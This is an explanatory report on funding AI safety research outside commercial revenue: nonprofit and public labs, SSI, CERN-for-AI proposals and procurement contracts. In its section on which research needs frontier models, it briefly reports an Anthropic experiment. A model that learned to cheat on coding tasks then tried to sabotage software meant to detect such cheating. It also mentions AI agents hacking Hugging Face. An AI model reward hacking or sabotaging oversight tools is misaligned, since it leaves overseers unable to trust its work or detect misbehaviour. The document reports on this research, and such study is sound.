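The nonprofit also had less control in practice than it had formally. Its board tried to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but the staff wanted him back, and several directors left instead. Chan Loui observed that employees had a financial interest in the company, while almost nobody was left at the nonprofit to take its side. The nonprofit had about $19 million in assets in 2022 and was supposed to control a business that investors later valued at $157 billion.

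Investors in two funding rounds then reportedly gained the right to take back $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not remove the nonprofit's control by certain dates, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI planned to buy the nonprofit out, leaving it with a minority stake and money for grants. Chan Loui doubted that any sum could make up for losing control, because the nonprofit existed to guide the development of AGI and would have much less influence over it through grants.

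Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped converting to a for-profit business. Later that year OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control but drop what Altman called its "complex capped-profit structure". Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked like one AGI project might dominate.

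OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after 18 months of negotiations that involved the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The business became a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept its oversight of the company and received a stake of about 26 per cent. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

Whether the foundation gained financially depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the old caps had allowed investors and employees to receive $500 billion in total, with everything above that going to the foundation. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion over its lifetime, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26 per cent stake would bring it $104 billion. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the foundation would have received $1.5 trillion under the caps but would now get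 $520 billion. The two arrangements give the foundation the same amount if OpenAI pays out about $676 billion. The real total of the caps is not public, but whatever it is, the foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse if it becomes extraordinarily profitable.

OpenAI's turn to investors left its foundation with a stake in the company worth more than a thousand times what donors gave the nonprofit between 2016 and 2019.

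Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion over its move away from nonprofit status, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In June, a federal judge dismissed a separate case in which Musk's AI company, xAI, accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

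## Labs that run without product revenue and how far they get

Since OpenAI took on investors in 2019, other organisations have built or studied AI models with money from donors and governments. None has the budget of a follower lab, yet they compete with commercial labs for researchers and chips. Some have found useful safety research that costs little.

### What donors and governments pay for now

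Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build safer AI. It began with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors, including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. That implies spending about $20 million a year.

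LawZero is developing what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. It could check AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was above a set threshold.

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that this guardrail was LawZero's immediate goal, though one of its executives thought the lab might eventually build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero was still choosing between these paths in July 2026, so it had no finished model to compare with those of the leading labs. It is also developing products it could sell, so it may eventually earn revenue. Its co-president, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff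 would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, according to LawZero (2026). That ceiling on future payments is a little over US$200 million, about seven times what the lab had at its launch. A leading lab spends that much on research computing in about three days.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014, has more experience training models. Its Olmo language models are fully open, meaning Ai2 publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Companies that release "open-weight" models often publish only the weights.

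Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. The National Science Foundation is also contributing $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million, to Ai2's five-year project to build open models for scientists.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo until 2026, conceded in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Ai2's work was "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with models of similar size. He also thought that fully open methods for the later stages of training were as far behind as ever and falling further behind. He is proud of Olmo, so he has little reason to understate its quality.

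Open-weight models from commercial companies are much closer to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the best of these models at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire, a technology news site, that such work was "really hard" to do inside a nonprofit. He said the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

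EleutherAI's founders met on Discord and set out to build an open alternative to GPT-3 after OpenAI kept that model's code private. By February 2025, EleutherAI had an annual budget of less than $3 million and had stopped trying to build the largest open models, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. It used grants from foundations and from the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI to study how models make decisions and to maintain training data and software for other researchers.

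OpenAI's history has made it harder for EleutherAI to raise money, because donors worry that it too might become a company. EleutherAI's director, Stella Biderman, said that foundations ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" She turned down a prominent venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million, more than 30 times the lab's annual budget, if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status.

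In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model trained at public expense. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Meta had released a Llama 3 model of the same size, trained on about as much text, in April 2024. By that measure, Apertus was 17 months behind a model that was not the most capable of its time. The research programme behind Apertus has about 20 million chip-hours a year on a public supercomputer, worth perhaps $40 million at $2 an hour.

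Britain's AI Security Institute, which mainly tests other developers' models, says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The equivalent American body will receive about $10 million this year.

All these organisations together spend much less than a follower lab would. Even if LawZero spent its whole C$300 million in one year and the Fund for Science and Technology gave Ai2 5 per cent of its assets, all their budgets together would total a little over $500 million, about half the lowest estimate of what a follower would spend on computing each year. Their distance from the frontier is therefore weak evidence of how a well-funded lab without customers would do.

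### A lab with investors and no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has much more money than any of these organisations, but that money comes from investors. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI in June 2024 and planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, the latter at a $32 billion valuation, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in July 2026, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict. That brings the total to about $8 billion for a company with roughly 50 employees. The money would cover a leading lab's research computing for four months, or a follower lab's for four to eight years if costs stayed flat.

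Outsiders cannot tell how far SSI is from the frontier, because it has released no model, product or research paper. After a rumoured launch in August 2026 did not happen, FutureSearch put the chance of any public release or announcement by the end of the year at 8 per cent. Nvidia (2026) said it had "rare access" to SSI's research before investing, but it also stands to gain from the deal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

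| Organisation | Main funders | Money | Staff | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Donors; Canada and Germany | About $20 million a year at launch; up to C$300 million committed since | About 40 (July 2026) | Research towards a guardrail for other models |
| Ai2 | Fund for Science and Technology; National Science Foundation; Nvidia | About $30 million a year for one project, plus the fund's grants | About 200 (March 2026) | Fully open models and scientific tools |
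| EleutherAI | Foundations and AI companies | Under $3 million a year (early 2025) | A small staff and hundreds of volunteers | Research, training data and software |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Computing worth perhaps $40 million a year | University researchers | A fully open model |
| AI Security Institute | British government | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Tests of leading models |
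| SSI | Investors | About $8 billion since 2024 | About 50 | Nothing public |

SSI has gone more than two years without customers because investors trust Sutskever's record, which few other founders could match. Those investors may wait longer than customers would, but they still want a return. Globes reported, without naming its source, that some were pressing for progress towards a product. Sutskever has also softened the original plan, saying in an interview that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

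### Hiring against companies that pay in shares

EleutherAI employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that top AI researchers could earn seven-figure salaries. By May 2026, The New York Times was describing offers of several million dollars.

Shares can be worth far more than salaries. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, a 225-fold increase. At that valuation, an early employee's shares worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 would be worth about $11 million, even if new share issues had halved the employee's portion of the company. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the AI Security Institute and now chairs it, was an early Anthropic investor. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after joining the institute,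 a choice he called "expensive".

The AI Security Institute has no shares to offer and pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. Pay at the top level consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The institute also contributes about £21,600 to the employee's pension. It advertises early access to unreleased models and "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure".

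The institute could afford to double its technical salaries if the government allowed it. If 100 technical staff all earned the current maximum, their pay would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. But paying each of them $2 million would cost $200 million, more than twice the budget.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith in September 2026 that government AI safety institutes have "had a hard time keeping and retaining staff". He gave no figures, and he was arguing that donors should build up expertise before governments are ready to regulate. But his remark fits what the institute's employees told The New York Times. Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, and some called the job a government "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay long.

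Pay was only part of the problem at Ai2. Farhadi left to work at a larger scale, and he and several leading researchers went to Microsoft. People familiar with the institute also blamed a change in its funding, according to *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering its Superintelligence team* (2026). The Fund for Science and Technology had replaced Ai2's overall yearly budget with funding for individual proposals. The fund said Ai2's work and mission were unchanged, and Hilf said its 2026 programmes were fully funded. Even so, researchers choosing between employers may not want a job that depends on the next proposal.

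Lambert also described researchers who had wanted to be professors but now felt they had to "chase money" in industry, and admitted nearly doing the same. Shares do not always keep people at a lab either. Gross left SSI for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company.

Grant-funded organisations can still hire on a modest scale. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). LawZero grew from 15 staff to about 40 in its first year and launched a campaign to fund more than 200 (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). A few hundred people may well accept lower pay for work they believe in. But Anthropic has some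 5,300 employees, and these cases give no evidence that a lab could fill that many posts without offering shares or something of similar value.

### Getting chips without customers

Large buyers reserve chips before the manufacturer has made them. In 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a young AI company, agreed with Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems over several years, starting in early 2027. Nvidia invested in the company as part of the deal. Memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities, are also scarce in 2026, so late buyers may have to wait even if they have the money.

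A lab funded by yearly grants can't easily commit to long chip leases. LawZero started with enough money for 18 months. If it had signed a five-year lease like the ones that finance Anthropic's chips, it would have owed payments for three and a half years after that money ran out.

Ai2 avoided this problem with a grant that lasts as long as the equipment probably will. It will spend most of the $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia on computing, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. The project won its funding in August 2025, and its first system was running near Austin, Texas, the following year, according to GeekWire. Over five years, the grant averages about $30 million a year. A leading lab spends that much on research computing in 11 hours.

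Companies have donated computing power to smaller labs too. The cloud provider CoreWeave supplied the 96 Nvidia A100 chips on which EleutherAI trained its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022. Those chips were enough to train an open model that other researchers could use, but not one that matched GPT-3.

National supercomputers offer more computing power. The AI Security Institute has priority access to public machines that cost more than £1.5 billion, but it shares them with other researchers, so only part of their capacity is available for safety work. Swiss researchers trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Alps has roughly 0.5% of that.

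Several groups can also share a cluster that none of them could fully use alone. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, set up a cluster of 256 A100 chips for outside safety researchers. It suits people who study existing models or train small ones, but is far too small for a follower lab.

LawZero will get dedicated computing in Canada through the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). It expects to spend most of its money on computing. With a dedicated cluster, it won't have to compete with other scientists for time on a public machine, and government backing should make long contracts easier to sign.

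SSI's arrangement is the largest. SSI said Nvidia's investment would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It also gets access to Nvidia's newest systems. A donor could pay for the same chips, but Nvidia has less reason to prioritize a lab in which it can't own shares.

Of these methods, only a large investment or a long government commitment could plausibly provide the $1 billion to $2 billion a year that a follower needs.

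### Which safety research needs a frontier model

A lab's need for computing depends on its research questions, and small models can answer some important ones. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested whether removing dangerous text from training data could prevent misuse of open-weight models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models kept their other abilities, and further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material largely failed to teach it to them. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering would have to be combined with other safeguards.

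The researchers had to control the training data from the start, but they did not need the newest model. Filtering may not work as well in much larger models, because a more capable model might infer the missing facts.

Other safety researchers can avoid paying to train a model by starting from open-weight models that companies have already trained. They can examine a model's internal workings or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, which is impossible when a company offers access only through a website. If Epoch AI's estimate holds for abilities it didn't measure, the best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the closed frontier.

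But weights do not show why a model behaves as it does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, identifies 16 technical challenges and argues that progress on them needs open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights. With fully open models such as Olmo and Apertus, researchers can trace a behaviour back to the training data. Researchers who rely on commercial open-weight models also need companies to keep releasing them.

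An organization can test the most capable models for dangerous abilities without building them, but it needs access to them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Mythos publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws across the world's networks. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States given access to test it, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

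The institute has no regulatory power, so this access depends on the companies' consent. How much they share is also unclear. The institute says its partnerships give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be partly true if companies discuss their safeguards and plans but withhold the methods that give them a commercial advantage.

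Companies sometimes ask outside researchers for help after something goes wrong. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which relies on grants, to help analyse the breach. The leading labs also fund some outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists have supported since October 2023. FAR.AI is one recipient.

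Some experiments require control over how a company trains its models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave it documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from the company's real training process. When they asked it to help write software to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials.

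An outside tester could have noticed the sabotage but could not easily have shown that learning to cheat caused it, because that required training the model and comparing its behaviour before and after. Anthropic's training tasks may have mattered more here than the model's size, and the company could share such tasks with outsiders. A follower lab could also develop its own tasks and run similar experiments. Ai2 can already do this with smaller models, but larger experiments would need far more computing than its current grants provide.

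## Proposals for a publicly funded frontier lab

Several researchers and think tanks have designed frontier labs for governments to fund. Many call their proposal a "CERN for AI", a label that the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to GCSP, a Swiss centre for security policy. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label for quite different things. CERN is both an international institution and a laboratory, as Chatham House points out, and some proposals copy only one of the two.

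### What the label covers

Under the most ambitious proposals, a publicly funded lab would build frontier models. Only such a lab could take over all of a safety lab's work. Its research computing would cost about $24 billion a year if it kept up with the frontier, or $1 billion to $2 billion a year if it followed behind.

Other proposals would pay for safety research and leave companies to build the models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. Such a project would still depend on commercial revenue, because customers would be paying for the models it studied.

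Some people use the label for an international institute that would test other developers' models, much as the AI Security Institute does for Britain. Testing models would cost far less than building them, but it would leave the developers' business unchanged.

Most existing projects supply computing power. Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as a decentralised way for partners around the world to pool computing power, data and talent. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) reviews several European plans, including a "CERN for AI in Science" that the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024. Physicists or doctors could use such a facility to apply AI in their own fields, but that has little to do with replacing a safety lab's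 commercial revenue.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Two months later the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published one of the most detailed designs for a public frontier lab, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. *CERN for AI* estimates that a competitive lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and its itemised budget comes to €31.5 billion.

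| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million per megawatt |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
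| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

The energy figure looks too high. Electricity would cost about €0.9 billion under the plan's own assumptions about power use and prices, though the difference hardly affects the total.

Juijn and colleagues want the lab to run three to ten programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do. They do not think Europe can beat American companies by using the same methods. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from early 2025, proposes reserving at least a quarter of spending on computing and staff for basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. The rest could go to training large models, developing applications and designing hardware.

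Member countries would control the lab through a board of national political representatives. The think tank expects governments to seek influence however the board is structured, and would rather they did so openly. The board would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to the lab's leaders. Two independent panels would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling up and releasing models. The founding members would be EU countries, other European countries and Canada. Countries that joined later could pay less for partial membership, which would exclude them from the most sensitive work.

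Companies would advise the lab but have no vote, though the plan relies on them for some of the money. Drug or chip companies that want secure computing might invest at the start, and others could fund particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property. Juijn and colleagues also suggest joint borrowing by EU countries, which agreed to borrow more than €700 billion during the pandemic. They acknowledge that borrowing would require a repayment plan, so the lab would have to be designed to pay for itself.

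The lab would at first publish its models for anyone to use. If models became too dangerous for that, it would license the weights to approved companies, which would build products on them and help fund its research. It would keep the most dangerous models to itself and sell access through its own product team, and at that stage it would resemble a commercial lab. It could also rent out spare computing capacity, but the think tank calls all this income unpredictable and advises the lab to budget cautiously.

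### The budget against 2026 costs

At roughly $1.15 to the euro, the plan would cost about $12 billion a year, including about $10 billion for computing. That computing budget is a little over two fifths of what a leading lab was spending on research computing in late 2026. If the leading lab's research computing spending grew by 70 per cent a year, it would total about $134 billion over three years, more than four times the $31 billion the European lab would spend on computing.

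Juijn and colleagues thought 200,000 GB200 units, which contain 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would make the lab competitive by 2026. In June 2026 Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, put the requirement at about 3 million such chips over four years. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) allows $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, compared with about $70,000 in the earlier plan. At the higher prices, the European lab's 400,000 chips and their buildings would cost $37 billion to $40 billion instead of $28 billion. Leicht warns that his figures, which include a premium for inexperienced builders, may be far off.

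The plan's assumption about pay is even further from Leicht's. Leicht budgets $40 billion over four years for about 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year, because a public lab would have to pay in cash what American labs pay in shares. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that money alone would solve the problem and argues that proponents of public AI projects misunderstand why governments struggle to keep technical experts.

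Europe's experience gives some support to that doubt. The Centre for Future Generations wants the lab to be a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. It points out that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But auditors found that EuroHPC had reached only 36 staff in 2023 after serious difficulty hiring. The think tank blames rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and says the new lab must avoid them.

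The lab's computing budget would, however, be about five times the upper estimate for a lab that stays a year behind the leaders. If a quarter of that budget went to basic research on trustworthy AI, that research would have about $2.6 billion of computing a year, nearly twice Anthropic's estimated safety computing. The plan would probably not keep a European lab at the frontier, but it could pay for a very large safety programme. It would need new money after about four years, when the chips would wear out or become obsolete.

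### Sovereign, allied and international versions

Leicht made his proposal in response to the US government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, which also cut off users in allied countries. He concludes that if frontier AI is decisive and access to American models is unreliable, other democracies will need their own frontier lab. The EU, Canada and Australia would start it, and Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later.

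He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Buying and housing chips would cost $275 billion to $300 billion, staff $65 billion, and temporary computing $25 billion. The coalition would spend $25 billion buying existing companies' teams and technology, and another $80 billion maintaining voters' support, for example through energy subsidies and payments to regions with data centres.

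Some of these estimates are loose. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the salaries he gives, they would cost less than $5 billion. The computing total is more convincing. If a leading lab spent $24 billion on research computing in the first year and increased that by 70 per cent each year, it would spend about $250 billion over four years.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a similar coalition of mid-sized powers that would aim to spend much less. It would combine computing that Europe and its partners already have or plan to build, and concentrate on promising methods that need less computing. The authors project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster to run it $20.6 billion. Final runs are a small part of research spending, so a full research programme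 would cost far more than either figure. They acknowledge that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have already left for American labs, and a new project would have to persuade them to return.

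*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a different coalition, a public-private partnership with US allies led by the American government. Countries would have a strong reason to join because members would get access to advanced chips. The plan avoids the greatest practical danger to Leicht's project, that Washington could stop Nvidia from supplying it. But it would do little for allies who want to depend less on Washington.

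In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, proposes that companies and countries merge their AI efforts into one civilian project. It would start with a small coalition that would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work out how to keep AI under control as it surpasses human ability, and only then build such systems. Brundage admits the idea still lacks a plan detailed enough to win over sceptical companies and governments.

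| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who may use the models | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | The EU, member countries and companies | A board of member countries; the lab's leaders run daily work | Anyone at first; approved companies if risks grow | Licences, spare computing and perhaps direct access |
| Leicht | Mainly the coalition's governments, which own the lab | Its founders, with senior officials as links to each government | Coalition governments and high-security companies first | Access to models, once it reaches the frontier |
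| Abecassis and colleagues | Member governments | Members collectively | Members, with guaranteed access | Reliable AI for industries that need control over it |
| US-led partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The United States leads | Its members, with benefits shared more widely | Probably products, since companies take part |
| Brundage | Countries and companies pool resources | A body accountable to all of humanity | People worldwide, through smaller versions of the models | Left open in Brundage's definition |

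### Whether a public lab would end the race

Publicly funded labs could still face the commercial pressures that their supporters often say they would escape. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki argue that their proposed lab would serve society instead of shareholders and so avoid many dangerous competitive dynamics. But they also propose a shareholder system that would pay participating countries and companies dividends from sales of the lab's models. Those shareholders might be more patient than Anthropic's, but they would still have a financial reason to want an early release.

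Leicht makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. His lab would have no consumer products for most of its first four years, so during that time it would have no reason to make products addictive or rush them into workplaces. But he expects political support to fade before the lab reaches the frontier, and he thinks getting there would take about two years if things went well. The lab's leaders would have to show progress before members began to leave. If the results of a safety test gave them reason to wait six months, they would face much the same choice as a company with a rival close behind.

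Governments also race for reasons other than sales. The United States hurried to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union even though Apollo had no customers. A sovereign AI lab would have military and economic importance as well as prestige, and a government that had spent $100 billion to avoid dependence on America would be reluctant to let it fall behind. Other countries might respond by speeding up their own AI development. Leicht expects the US government to tolerate the project only as long as it thinks the project will fail.

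Critics therefore have good reason to call a European or allied frontier lab another competitor in the AI race. They also doubt that such a lab could be ready in time. Agreeing on members, sites and shares of the cost could take years, while the leaders' models improve every few months. Leicht thinks governments can move faster in an emergency, and cites the liquefied gas terminals that Germany built within ten months in 2022. Data centres are harder to build, and a coalition would have to agree on many of them.

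Brundage's version could reduce the pressure to race, because it would put one project so far ahead that a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. But until nearly all the leading developers joined, or governments denied the others enough chips, the merged project would be another strong competitor. Buying out the companies would also be expensive. Anthropic's shares alone were worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, three times the cost of Leicht's project.

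A merger of Western labs would still leave China as a competitor. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI lab. This addresses the rivalry directly, but it would end the race only if companies in both countries stopped competing with the joint lab.

Public money could also free a lab that trails the leading companies from pressure to release products, if funders guaranteed its budget for many years and didn't ask it to earn revenue or catch up. The lab proposed by the Centre for Future Generations could become such a lab if its members gave up the idea of funding it through sales. It wouldn't slow the leading companies, but its researchers could decide when a model was ready.

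Leicht thinks a public follower would waste money. If the United States withheld its best models from other countries, a follower would fall too far behind to protect anyone's independence, and if it kept selling them, other countries could buy them instead. This is a strong objection to a follower meant to provide sovereignty, but it matters less for safety research, because researchers can learn a good deal from models that are a year old.

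### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks think a joint lab would distract governments from regulation. They want countries to agree first on red lines, meaning things that no developer may build or allow its systems to do. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, would then check that developers complied. They see weak enforcement and a lack of political will as bigger problems for AI safety than a lack of research. They think a merger of the leading companies would help but is very unlikely, and that a new European lab, though politically possible, would not restrain any developer.

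One reason to prefer a joint lab, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, is that rival countries could share the economic gains from AI. Limits on AI are harder to accept than limits on missiles. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something else, but the AI systems that might strengthen an army can also make the economy grow. Losing that growth is a serious problem for any treaty that would halt AI development, but less so for narrow red lines. A ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons, for instance, would cost the economy very little.

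Inspectors would also need technology that isn't ready. Brundage wants governments and companies to develop location trackers for chips and unique identifiers that nobody can alter, which could make more kinds of agreement possible. Governments could pay for this work without funding a frontier lab.

Governments also don't have to choose between the two. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty alongside its US-led partnership, and would reward governments that join any of them with access to chips. It acknowledges that building these institutions may take years or decades.

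A single merged project would need inspectors to make sure that nobody was training a rival model elsewhere, but an inspection agency could work without a joint lab. The case for starting with inspection is therefore strong if the aim is to slow the race. It is weaker for countries that want AI they control, because inspection would not provide it.

Either institution could lose its political support. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) argues that bodies inside governments are politically fragile, and notes that the United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute within two years. An international treaty might protect an agency or a lab better, but would take longer to negotiate.

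### What governments have adopted

The EU's pilot Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is meant to pool AI resources for scientists, but it is far from being a frontier lab. The Centre for Future Generations has urged the European Commission to give RAISE a central base for researchers, concentrated computing, and in-house teams working on ambitious projects such as more trustworthy general-purpose models.

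Europe's computing programmes are also spread across many sites. The EU's AI Factories scheme, which upgrades public supercomputers, limits computing investment to €400 million per site. The think tank estimates that this would buy and connect about 5,000 GB200 units, a fortieth of what its plan requires.

Abecassis and colleagues expected five of the planned gigafactories, with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, by 2027. Together they would have more chips than the Centre for Future Generations asked for in 2024, but they would not form a single laboratory.

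CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hoos and Irgens, who want a single research centre, have warned against diluting the idea. Leicht, who wants a much larger project, accuses the Commission of repeatedly making good ideas less ambitious.

LawZero, backed by Canada and Germany, is closer to a jointly funded safety lab, but the two governments' commitment is less than 1 per cent of the Centre for Future Generations' three-year budget.

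## Contracts, prizes and advance purchase commitments

A government or foundation can pay a lab for particular results without owning the lab. The lab would then earn its money from a few institutional buyers instead of the public. Buyers can pay while the work is under way, through research contracts and milestone payments, or after it succeeds, through prizes and advance market commitments. Paying later reduces what buyers lose on failed work, but the lab must raise more money elsewhere to cover its costs until then.

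### Contracts and milestone payments

In a research contract, the buyer and the lab agree on a programme of work, a price and a timetable, and the buyer normally pays as the work proceeds. If the research fails despite an honest effort, the lab usually keeps the money. Milestone payments shift part of the risk of failure to the lab. The two sides divide the project into steps and agree in advance on the payment for each step and what will prove that it is complete. A lab that misses a step has to cover the cost of that step itself, and the buyer can end the project at that point.

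NASA paid by milestone when it needed new spacecraft to take supplies to the International Space Station. Under a programme that began in 2006, it paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million for completing steps such as design reviews, engine tests and demonstration flights. The final result was easy to check, because the spacecraft had to reach the station with its cargo. SpaceX's arrived in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013.

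Both companies also invested large sums of their own money, partly because NASA had ordered 20 supply flights for $3.5 billion in 2008, before either craft had flown. NASA ended its agreement with a third company, Rocketplane Kistler, in 2007 after the company failed to raise enough money from investors.

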